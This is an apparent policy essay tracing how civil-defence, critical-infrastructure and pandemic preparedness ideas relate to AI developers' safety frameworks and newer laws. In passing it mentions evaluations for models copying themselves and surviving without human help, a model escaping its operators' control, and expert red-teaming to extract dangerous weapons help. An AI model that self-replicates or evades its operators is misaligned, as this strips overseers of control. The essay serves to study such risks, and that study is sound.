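# Vital Systems Security and Pandemic Preparedness as Templates for AI Preparedness Frameworks

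## Preparedness as a way of governing uncertain threats

Preparedness is a way of governing threats whose probability nobody can calculate. Planners imagine that the event has already happened, look for the weaknesses it would expose, and decide in advance which signs will trigger a response and what the response will be. Governments developed this method in the twentieth century, chiefly for nuclear war, and later applied it to natural disasters, infrastructure failures and epidemics. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish similarly structured plans for catastrophes their systems might cause, and governments have begun to plan for the same dangers. Many of the terms useful for judging the AI plans come from the sizeable literature on earlier preparedness, written mostly by anthropologists, sociologists and geographers.

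### Insurance, precaution, preemption and preparedness

The geographer Ben Anderson's *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010) compares three ways in which liberal democracies act on a future they cannot predict. Insurance, which the paper mentions only in passing, is the best place to begin because the other three approaches take over where insurance stops working. Influenza can serve as the example, since governments and firms have tried all four approaches on it.

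An insurer pools many people's exposure to a loss whose frequency is known from past records. Ordinary winter influenza suits this approach because it returns every year, so a health insurer can use past claims to estimate next winter's bill and spread the cost over everyone's premiums. Influenza pandemics, in which a new strain meets a population with little immunity, are much rarer. Those of 1918, 1957 and 1968 are too few to establish a frequency, and their death tolls differed enormously. Insurers have tried to extend their methods to such events. Anderson describes a model from the firm Risk Management Solutions that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, varying the infectiousness and lethality of the virus, the place of the outbreak and the countermeasures, and estimates losses across the set. The model draws on data from real epidemics, but its results also depend on its makers'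 judgement of which pandemics are possible. In *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2007) argues that preparedness becomes prominent when a threat can no longer be managed by calculating probabilities.

Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. In Anderson's account, it begins once a definite threat has been identified, however uncertain the science, and restrictions must come before the damage becomes irreversible. The difficulty is keeping them in proportion to the threat, since restrictions have drawbacks too. In October 2014, for example, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, although no such experiment was known to have started an outbreak.

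The experiments themselves are closer to preemption, acting against a threat before it has formed. Researchers had altered an avian strain until it could pass through the air between ferrets, partly to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Anderson's main case of preemption is the US-led war in Iraq, but he also lists the creation of new viruses to control infectious disease. He stresses that preemption changes the situation it acts on by starting a new process, which may bring new dangers, whereas precaution halts an existing process from outside.

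Preparedness aims to limit the effects of an event rather than make it less likely. Anderson places its work in the period after something has gone wrong, when those effects could spread through the systems people rely on. To prepare for a pandemic, a hospital works out how many ventilators it would need, a health ministry stockpiles antiviral drugs and signs vaccine contracts, and an electricity company decides how to staff a control room when a third of its operators are ill. Much of this would also help in an earthquake, which is why Anderson describes the future that planners imagine here as "generic".

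Anderson says that several of these approaches can coexist in the response to one event. People also use the terms loosely. He opens with Western states culling birds abroad to "prepare" for avian flu, but a cull meant to keep a pandemic from starting better fits his definition of precaution. The distinction is still useful because the approaches have different requirements. Insurance needs a long record of past events, and precaution needs a named activity and somebody with the authority to restrict it. Preparedness can start with only a plausible event and an organisation willing to plan for it, which probably explains much of its spread. It also means that a plan can be complete without addressing the cause of the danger.

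### Three kinds of security

Lakoff developed his account of preparedness with Stephen Collier, who studies city and regional planning. Their central term is vital systems security, which they were already using in a February 2006 working paper, *Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff, 2006). The term refers to the effort to make systems such as power, water, transport and health care less vulnerable to disruptive events. They contrasted it with two older kinds of security.

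Sovereign state security is the oldest of these. It protects a territory and its government against enemies, mainly with armies, police and diplomacy. Population security developed in the nineteenth century, when governments began to count births, deaths, accidents and illnesses and found that the totals were fairly regular from year to year. Because these harms were regular, states could respond with standing measures such as sewers, vaccination, factory inspection and social insurance. Vital systems security developed in the twentieth century. It protects the systems on which collective life depends against anything that might interrupt them, whether a bomber, a flood or a virus. Planners cannot count such events, so they study how the systems would fail. All three kinds of security persist, and a single government department may practise more than one.

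The difference shows in the early response to COVID-19. Interviewed by Joanne Nucho in *Succeeding through Failure*, Lakoff pointed to the slogan "flattening the curve". School and business closures were meant to spread cases out over time so that hospitals could keep working, not to lower the total number of cases. A planner thinking about population security would have looked first at that total. Lakoff made a similar observation about "essential workers", a category that officials derived from lists of critical infrastructure. These workers had to keep going to work because the systems depended on them.

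*Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff 2015), an article with the same title as the working paper, calls this "reflexive biopolitics". Biopolitics is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for governing a population's life and health. "Reflexive" refers to the sociologist Ulrich Beck's argument that the technologies that freed modern societies from hunger and disease have become sources of danger. For example, an electricity grid makes modern medicine possible but also makes every hospital depend on it.

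Collier and Lakoff's most contested claim in the article is that vital systems security works through technical planning inside normal constitutional government and needs no extraordinary executive powers. They were replying to the many scholars who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, followed the philosopher Giorgio Agamben in describing emergency as the moment when a ruler suspends the law, and in warning that such suspension had become routine. Collier's *'Security, Economy, Population'* (2018) gives the history behind their view. When Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, the US executive had neither the expert staff nor the legal authority to manage an economic collapse, so he took exceptional powers, and the Supreme Court soon ruled against them. Reformers concluded that the authority had to exist before an emergency. Congress therefore wrote standby powers into ordinary statutes,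 gave many of them to expert bodies, and generally kept legislative oversight. Collier's example is the Banking Act of 1935, which concentrated discretion in the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while shielding the board from the president.

The evidence for the claim is mostly American, and much of it concerns economic management. Adey, Anderson and Graham agree in *Governing Emergencies* that suspending the law is only one of several ways to govern an emergency, but add that the others are not necessarily separate from it. A government with an excellent continuity plan can still declare martial law. The argument is therefore more persuasive as an account of what planning makes possible than as a prediction of what governments will do. It also depends on public trust in expert agencies, which the reformers took for granted. Lakoff told Nucho that they had not foreseen today's widespread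 distrust, and Collier worried in 2018 that hostile politicians would destroy the agencies.

### From bombing targets to critical infrastructure

The practice of seeing a country as a set of vulnerable systems began with plans for bombing enemy industry. Collier and Lakoff's chapter on the vulnerability of vital systems starts with air war theorists who looked for "vital targets" in that industry. In the 1930s, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School reasoned that bombers could cripple an enemy's war production by destroying the few systems it depended on, rather than the whole economy. In the Second World War, however, German weapons production held up under massive bombing. Analysts later found that German industry had spare capacity and could substitute one input for another. Lakoff describes this as one source of the modern idea of resilience, the ability of a system to absorb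 a shock and go on working.

A Soviet planner could use the same analysis that had identified the weak points of the German economy to find those of the American one. Collier and Lakoff, in *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, describe how this became an official concern in the 1950s, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb tests. Until then, civil defence had meant evacuation, emergency response and the repair of local services in a bombed city. Strategists now expected whole cities to be destroyed, and they began to plan for the survival of the national economy.

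The Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency most involved, recorded on computer tape the location, shipments and employment of some 20,000 factories, the 400 largest power stations, and the distribution of the population across 25,000 places. Its staff could then use an early Univac computer to simulate attacks and add up the damage. Arthur Flemming, who headed the office, told a congressional committee in 1956 that staff could use this method to estimate which plants an attack would destroy, but not yet how far production would fall, because every finished product depended on a long chain of suppliers and subcontractors.

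Walmer Strope, an analyst at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory, gave the committee a small example of the problem. Suppose a dry dock for ship repair can withstand a blast of fifty pounds per square inch, but the nearby power plant that supplies its electricity can withstand only five. The dock's extra strength is useless, since any blast above five pounds will stop the work. Strope proposed extending this "weak-link" analysis from the single installation to the target area and finally to the nation, and other researchers tried to do so over the next few years. A 1960 Stanford Research Institute study treated the country's petroleum pipelines as one network and examined how losing each component would affect the whole. The National Planning Association built a computer model of the US economy as thousands of interlinked activities.

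The analysts needed a description of a Soviet attack detailed enough to run through the model, but not an estimate of how likely the attack was. The output was a list of weaknesses to repair. A later planner could use most of the same procedure to prepare for a hurricane.

That substitution became doctrine under the name of all-hazards planning. Its premise is that governments have to do similar things in disasters with very different causes, such as communicate, move supplies, shelter people and restore power, so it makes sense to build those capacities once and leave the separate causes to specialists. In 1979 President Carter brought the scattered federal programmes together in the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Lakoff describes the American arrangement as a small central office that has little operational capacity of its own and coordinates other agencies and the state and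 local authorities. He calls it precarious because it works only with competent leadership and relationships maintained over years.

The last step came in the 1990s, when worry about terrorism led Americans to see their ageing bridges, pipes and power lines as targets. They had long known that these structures were decaying, but the word "critical" came into serious use only then, according to the article *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. President Clinton appointed a commission on the subject in 1996 and ordered a national protection programme in 1998. After the 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act legally defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss "would have a debilitating impact" on the nation. Computers had also made Strope's problem worse. Power, transport, finance and communications had once been fairly independent, but growing links between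 them raised the risk that one failure would set off the next, according to *Critical Infrastructure* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Lakoff distinguishes between maintaining infrastructure and preparing for its sudden loss, a distinction planners easily overlook. A preparedness plan is not fully tested until the event happens, and sometimes the system then proves weaker than assumed, as the New Orleans levees did during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

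### How disease became a preparedness problem

For most of the twentieth century, health officials treated infectious disease as a problem of population security. They counted cases, improved living conditions and vaccinated people. Lakoff (2008), in *The generic biothreat or, how we became unprepared*, argues that over about three decades US officials came to see it also, and perhaps more so, as a problem of preparedness. The 1976 swine flu campaign is an early episode in his account.

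On 3 February 1976, the New Jersey health department sent virus samples from sick army recruits at Fort Dix to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. By the middle of the month, CDC laboratories had found a strain similar to the virus of the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, but searches in the surrounding communities found no further cases. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe these events in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. David Sencer directed the CDC at the time and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme, so they are well informed but are also defending their own work.

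The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. People under fifty had no antibodies to the strain, but there was a chance to have vaccine ready before the next influenza season, which had never been possible on a large scale in earlier pandemics. There was also a deadline, because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's ordinary batch. They would normally now slaughter the roosters, and then could not resume production for several months.

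This deadline applied only to making the vaccine, not to injecting it, and one adviser proposed stockpiling the doses and waiting. The others disagreed, and one said they had to offer the vaccine to everybody: "If we believe in prevention, we have no alternative." Sencer's memorandum of 13 March set out four options, ranging from leaving the matter to the market to a wholly federal programme. It recommended that the federal government buy enough vaccine for the whole population and pay the states to administer it, because the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the programme flanked by Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and Congress voted $137 million.

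The manufacturers refused to release any vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects, which the public took as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. Vaccination finally started in the autumn and reached 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated, and most epidemiologists concluded that there were more cases than chance would explain. During a pandemic, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed this small risk. But no pandemic had come, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

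Joseph Califano had to decide within two weeks of becoming health secretary whether to release the vaccine that his predecessors had withheld. He recalls this in his introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair*, the study of the episode that he commissioned from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg. Califano allowed people at high risk to be vaccinated against the ordinary strain, and he dismissed Sencer.

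The decision is harder to judge than its outcome suggests. Sencer and Millar maintain that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, although they concede that starting to vaccinate on the evidence from Fort Dix alone is open to serious question. They argue that a vaccination campaign begun after the virus had spread might not have caught up with it. They note that in 1918 several months passed between an outbreak at an army camp in spring and the widespread epidemics of late summer, so the lack of spread in spring 1976 was weak evidence that the danger had passed. The World Health Organization (WHO) chose to wait and see. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) presents that choice less favorably than hindsight would. It attributes the choice to member states' limited ability to make vaccine and to worries about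 unstable live-virus vaccines, and finds that the WHO was relying on a patchy surveillance system.

The campaign did not separate preparing from acting. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March, stored it, and named in advance the evidence of spread that would start the injections. They would still have had to address Sencer's worry about speed, but by deciding how much evidence to require. Instead, a single decision, which the president had attached his name to, covered both ordering the vaccine and giving it. One lesson that Sencer and Millar themselves draw is that a programme is harder to modify or stop when it begins as a presidential initiative.

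While health officials were trying to prevent a pandemic by vaccinating the whole population, a different approach was developing elsewhere in government. Lakoff's article gives much attention to Robert Kupperman, a government scientist who treated many kinds of crisis as one management problem. In his view, officials in any crisis run short of reliable information and clear lines of authority, and rehearsals can reveal these gaps beforehand. The approach reached public health through concern about terrorism. During the 1990s, specialists in emerging diseases and national security officials began to describe natural epidemics and biological weapons as a single threat that called for the same laboratories, stockpiles and surveillance. In June 2001, former senior officials acted out a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter, and a few months later someone mailed anthrax to politicians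 and journalists. Cooper (2006), in *Preempting Emergence*, observed that US defence policy had by then largely stopped separating public health from warfare. She reads this as preemption more than preparedness, a fair description of research meant to counter pathogens that did not yet exist.

The pandemic plans of the 2000s grew from this mixture. The review *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* names the September 2001 attacks as a strong impetus, followed by SARS in 2002–2003 and the avian influenza strain H5N1. In 2005, countries revised the International Health Regulations to tighten surveillance and improve compliance by member states. The US government published a national strategy for pandemic influenza that year, and the WHO linked national measures to a scale of alert phases. Lakoff's 2017 book *Unprepared* examines how far such efforts had inherited the scenario exercises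 and vulnerability analysis of the Cold War.

Lakoff criticises what this inheritance leaves out. Poverty, bad housing and poor access to medical care strongly affect who falls ill, and the older public health was concerned with all of them. The Cultural Anthropology companion page to his 2008 article, *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared*, describes how they get overlooked once prevention is no longer the main purpose. Exercises tend to miss them too, because players look for missing stockpiles and confused chains of command. After COVID-19, Lakoff told Nucho that inequality, political polarisation and distrust of experts are also hard to recognise as causes of failure within a preparedness framework. The usual response to a failure is more exercises and better early warning. Exercises still have value, but there is reason to doubt that fixing a long list of gaps is enough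 to ensure safety.

### Scenario, threshold and response plan

Three devices recur in this history and are the ones to look for in AI preparedness frameworks: planning scenarios, thresholds and response plans. A planning scenario is a hypothetical event, not a forecast, against which people test their plans, such as the attacks that mobilisation planners simulated on the Univac. A threshold is a sign, chosen in advance, at which an organisation changes what it is doing. The swine flu campaign had no threshold between manufacturing the vaccine and injecting it. A response plan sets out who will do what once a threshold is reached, and with which resources and legal authority.

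A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers cannot infer a model's abilities from its design, so they test for them with capability evaluations. An evaluation might test whether a model can help a person with little training produce a pathogen, or whether it can break into a computer network unaided. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for catastrophic risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. These documents typically describe the harms the company fears, set capability thresholds, and require stricter safeguards at each one. Evaluations play roughly the same role in these frameworks as disease surveillance does in a pandemic plan.

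By Anderson's definitions, much of an AI preparedness framework is precaution. A rule that holds back a model until its safeguards are adequate is meant to prevent the harm entirely. Plans for the hours after a dangerous model is stolen, or is no longer under its operators' control, are preparedness in his narrower sense.

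## How preparedness methods reached AI companies and governments

AI frameworks resemble older emergency plans, but the resemblance alone does not show where the frameworks came from. The people who wrote them may have copied an older practice and acknowledged it, or worked with people who knew it. They may also have developed the same methods independently, since anyone planning for an event that has never happened is likely to end up with scenarios, warning signs and prepared responses. The clearest acknowledged source is laboratory biosafety, the practice of handling dangerous organisms without letting them escape. There is much weaker evidence that the frameworks derive from civil defence or pandemic planning.

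### The first frameworks

The idea first became known as "responsible scaling", where scaling means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. It came from ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and is now the independent non-profit METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanked Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

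The group wanted each developer to decide five things in advance: which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections would contain them, how to detect early signs of them, what to do if abilities advanced faster than protections, and how outsiders could check that the company was keeping its commitments. For example, a developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft before it built a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and would need monitoring and usage restrictions in place before it released the model.

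Anthropic (2023) was the first major AI company to adopt such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its own account. In the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy concerns catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter precautions than the last, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2.

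A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that Anthropic had chosen to reveal early signs of a model copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic required two sorts of safeguard for such models. Containment measures, due before training, chiefly protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who holds them to run a copy. Deployment measures, due before anyone used the model, included a test that the model passed only if leading experts could not extract dangerous help after dozens of hours of trying on each topic.

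Abilities can appear partway through training, so Anthropic promised to test every three months and whenever "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. If a warning came before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic might loosen the rules after consulting governments.

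OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. It grades a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In the CBRN category, the risk is medium if the model helps existing experts make a known weapon, high if it lets somebody with an introductory university biology course do so, and critical if it lets anybody do so. OpenAI called these levels speculative.

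Each model would receive two grades per category, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those graded high or below. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report monthly, and a Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

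Although OpenAI's document used new vocabulary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged it structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline, and OpenAI linked to that outline when it acknowledged other organisations' work. The resemblance between the two company frameworks therefore has a documented explanation, since both companies knew the outline and one had help from ARC Evals.

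### If-then commitments

Both frameworks depend on a conditional promise, now usually called an if-then commitment. The company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. The phrase appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in which a group of prominent AI researchers and other academics, including Bengio and Hinton, urged companies to make such promises until regulation was ready. Karnofsky gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He credited the term to an earlier paper, most likely the one by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues.

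Karnofsky's worked example shows how much a single if-then commitment has to specify. The commitment applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagined this person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

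This form is politically attractive because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, since it requires little until the condition is met. Their disagreement shifts to whether a given test shows that a model has the ability, and Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out the ability completely.

He also limited the method to dangers where prevention, as opposed to response, is feasible and important, and thought it poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. A company could therefore keep all its if-then commitments and still have no plan for responding to a catastrophe.

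### The biosafety analogy

Anthropic said it had modelled its levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), recalled devising the system himself and spending 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months.

Biosafety levels come from a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. Each of the four levels is a set of practices, equipment and building features. A laboratory chooses a level by considering how easily an organism infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and what work the staff plan to do.

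| Level | Biosafety | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms that do not make healthy adults ill; ordinary good laboratory practice | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program; no special measures |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella; restricted access and protective cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; security against opportunistic attackers |
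| 3 | Organisms that can spread through the air and kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium; controlled airflow and sealed entrances | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy; security against non-state attackers and expert testing |
| 4 | Life-threatening organisms that usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus; air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated facility | Left undefined until Anthropic was ready to train ASL-3 models |

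In both biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the level strictly refers to a set of precautions, although people also speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model". Both systems leave low-risk work almost free of restrictions. A vaccine can justify moving an organism to a lower level, and Anthropic similarly allowed for moving a model to a lower level if society's defences improved. It also allowed this if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, which is more doubtful, because a model that answers follow-up questions may still be more useful to an attacker than a web page, and a web search may leave traces that the police can use.

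The main difference is that biosafety levels cover organisms that already exist. The specialists who assigned Marburg virus to the fourth level could study outbreaks and laboratory infections, and engineers know how to build the rooms the manual describes. In 2023, ASL-3 described abilities that Anthropic believed no model yet had, and ASL-4 consisted of little more than early guesses. Anthropic acknowledged this, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". Some of the safeguards did not exist either. Amodei told the summit that a publicly released ASL-3 model must never give out dangerous CBRN information, even under attack by world experts, and that this would require research breakthroughs.

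Anthropic replied that a company can add the higher levels as it learns. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and to continue this way for later levels, because anything it wrote in 2023 about distant levels would almost certainly turn out wrong. This reasonably answers the charge of incompleteness, and biosafety officials have also revised their manual repeatedly. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, observed that Anthropic's October 2024 policy still left its highest thresholds undefined. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one of several revisions, included a further CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

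The reply is weaker on who writes the next level, and when. A company is most likely to write it when it is about to build the model and has the most to lose from a strict definition. The vaccine advisers of March 1976 were in a similar position, deciding under a manufacturing deadline how much evidence would be enough. By contrast, more than 200 experts from federal agencies and scientific societies contribute to the biosafety manual. It is only advisory, but regulators rely on it, and the laboratories that have to follow it do not each write their own.

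Biosafety also calls for stricter precautions than may prove necessary when an organism is not yet understood. The equivalent for AI would be to treat a new model as dangerous until tests had cleared it. Anthropic instead kept a model at the lower level until a test showed warning signs, although its safety margin restored some of the caution.

Two further differences limit how far the analogy can guide a drafter. First, a finished AI model can gain abilities through better prompts, added tools or a little extra training, whereas a frozen virus sample stays the same unless a laboratory alters it, as happened in the ferret experiments. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-3 by what a model could do after further work costing less than 1 per cent of its original training. Second, a laboratory is meant to keep the organism inside, whereas an AI company sells access to its model. Biosafety is therefore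 a good pattern for guarding model weights but offers almost no guidance on letting the public use something dangerous safely.

### Emergency planning and other ancestors

In 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models and said it had modelled the body on its COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. The vaccine taskforce was admired for buying and developing vaccines quickly, and the government wanted similar speed in building British AI capability and making models safe. Nothing in the announcement suggests that ministers were also adopting the scenarios or alert phases of pandemic planning. The AI taskforce soon turned to testing models for dangerous abilities and became the UK AI Safety Institute.

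Of the people behind the frameworks, Karnofsky has the best-documented connection to preparedness methods. In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) described commissioning several dozen studies of standards in other fields to inform possible standards for AI. For one of these, *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, Rose Hadshar spent about forty hours in the summer of 2023 on background reading and expert interviews. So at least one person who helped frame responsible scaling was deliberately studying biosafety in the months before Anthropic's policy appeared. This makes it plausible that biosafety influenced the policy, but Amodei does not mention the studies in his account of devising the levels himself.

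OpenAI's framework looks the most like emergency planning. The company promised safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. It also said it would forecast dangerous abilities so that slow work, such as strengthening security, could start early. The framework included short scenarios, similar to the exercises of the planners who simulated attacks on the Univac. In one, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique, projects that a model still in training will reach critical cyber ability within six months, and asks for an emergency decision.

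OpenAI named no pandemic plan or civil-defence programme as the model for its preparedness framework. In a statement to the US Senate while the company was still writing the framework, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI described it as a distillation of the company's own latest lessons. Hospitals, airlines and software companies all hold drills, and OpenAI's staff could have learned the habit from any of them. The evidence so far shows that OpenAI's methods resemble those of earlier preparedness programmes, but not that OpenAI took them from there. Collier and Lakoff's history therefore does not explain how OpenAI came to use drills and scenarios, but it is still useful for judging them, because they can fail in the same ways wherever a company found them.

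Other parts of the frameworks come more clearly from industry. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Bengio and colleagues cited those industries when they proposed that AI developers do the same. A safety case requires the developer to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable, whereas under a threshold, work continues until somebody finds a sign of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

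Computer security contributed even more of the detail. Anthropic's containment measures include limiting access to staff who need it, watching for insider threats and dividing up secret information, which are all familiar practices at companies with valuable data. When developing its ASL-3 security measures, Anthropic consulted the researchers preparing a report on protecting model weights for RAND, a research institute. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment paper that RAND's guidelines, which match the strength of security to the type of attacker, feature prominently in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Red teaming, in which a group attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had long been common in military and computer security.

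Anthropic also proposed experiments that resemble medical trials. Researchers would give one group of participants access to a model, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how far each got with a difficult task. The difference in their results is the model's uplift, the ability it gives people beyond what their existing tools provide.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Governments took up the idea within weeks. The British government promoted it as "responsible capability scaling" and asked leading companies about their policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Anthropic's response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, explained that the company had published its own policy partly because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI also published documents under that heading, according to the Federation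 of American Scientists. Amodei told the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The Federation worried that they might make regulation seem less urgent by making companies appear careful.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless reduced, explain how it would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one. It would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. The signatories also agreed that trusted outsiders, including their home governments as appropriate, should have a say in the thresholds. Pistillo notes that seventeen Chinese developers separately made voluntary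 commitments to manage risk, with "realistic" safety baselines.

The Seoul text let companies choose their own thresholds, and the results varied. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described its existing framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December of that year, although twenty companies had signed the commitments by then. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development, so a company could publish a framework without making an if-then commitment. NVIDIA and Cohere focused less on catastrophe and more on risks specific to particular uses.

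The European Union followed with its AI Act, which places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic had already promised to define the next level in advance, and the Code requires this of all signatories, though each company still decides where to set that tier.

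California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses its models against them. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which imposes a similar duty. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents.

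The California law requires each company to decide for itself at what level of AI ability safeguards become mandatory, publish that decision and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework may therefore now be breaking the law. This partly answers the complaint that voluntary promises depend on goodwill. It may also lead cautious legal departments to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than an exact one.

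OpenAI has since separated its legal commitments from its wider policy. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the California law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document covers the four risks that the European code singles out: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to METR, the second version of the Preparedness Framework tracked only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Assessing OpenAI's plans now requires reading both documents and checking which one contains a given promise.

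## Choosing which dangers to plan for

Planners first list the dangers they will plan for, and a danger left off the list gets no scenario, threshold or response plan of its own. To make the list, infrastructure planners start from the systems a country cannot do without, officials who compile a national risk register start from events, and AI developers start from the abilities of their models.

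### Inventories and risk registers

Infrastructure planners start by listing critical sectors. A 2013 US presidential directive, for example, named sixteen, including energy, water, food, finance and health care, and made federal agencies responsible for them. Within each sector, planners look for the plants, cables and control rooms whose loss would stop the service. They then trace what those sites need from other sectors, as Strope did with his dry dock and its power plant. The directive singled out energy and communications because all the other sectors rely on them.

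Tracing how essential services depend on one another can change a danger's ranking. The loss of drinking water had the lowest of five impact scores in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), but the highest a year later. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the change to further analysis that found much larger effects on essential services, since hospitals, schools and care homes struggle without water. The guide also describes a "domino effect" in which a national power failure quickly stops water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications.

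The register is the public version of a classified assessment. Each entry describes a bad but plausible version of an event, and the responsible department estimates the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years. For deliberate attacks the period is two years, because such threats change faster. Analysts assess these by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2 per cent, and a score of 5 means a chance above 25 per cent.

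Officials score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage, essential services and public behaviour, and combine the results. For deaths, a score of 1 means up to eight and a score of 5 means more than 1,000. Outside experts then challenge the scores.

The method expresses likelihood as percentages, although it is meant for threats of unknown probability. Officials have long records of floods, but nothing comparable for a cyberattack that disables police systems. To partly allow for this, they use broad likelihood bands, each about five times higher than the one below, and attach a confidence rating to every score. The scores are precise enough to prioritize preparations, but they are a poor basis for calculating expected losses.

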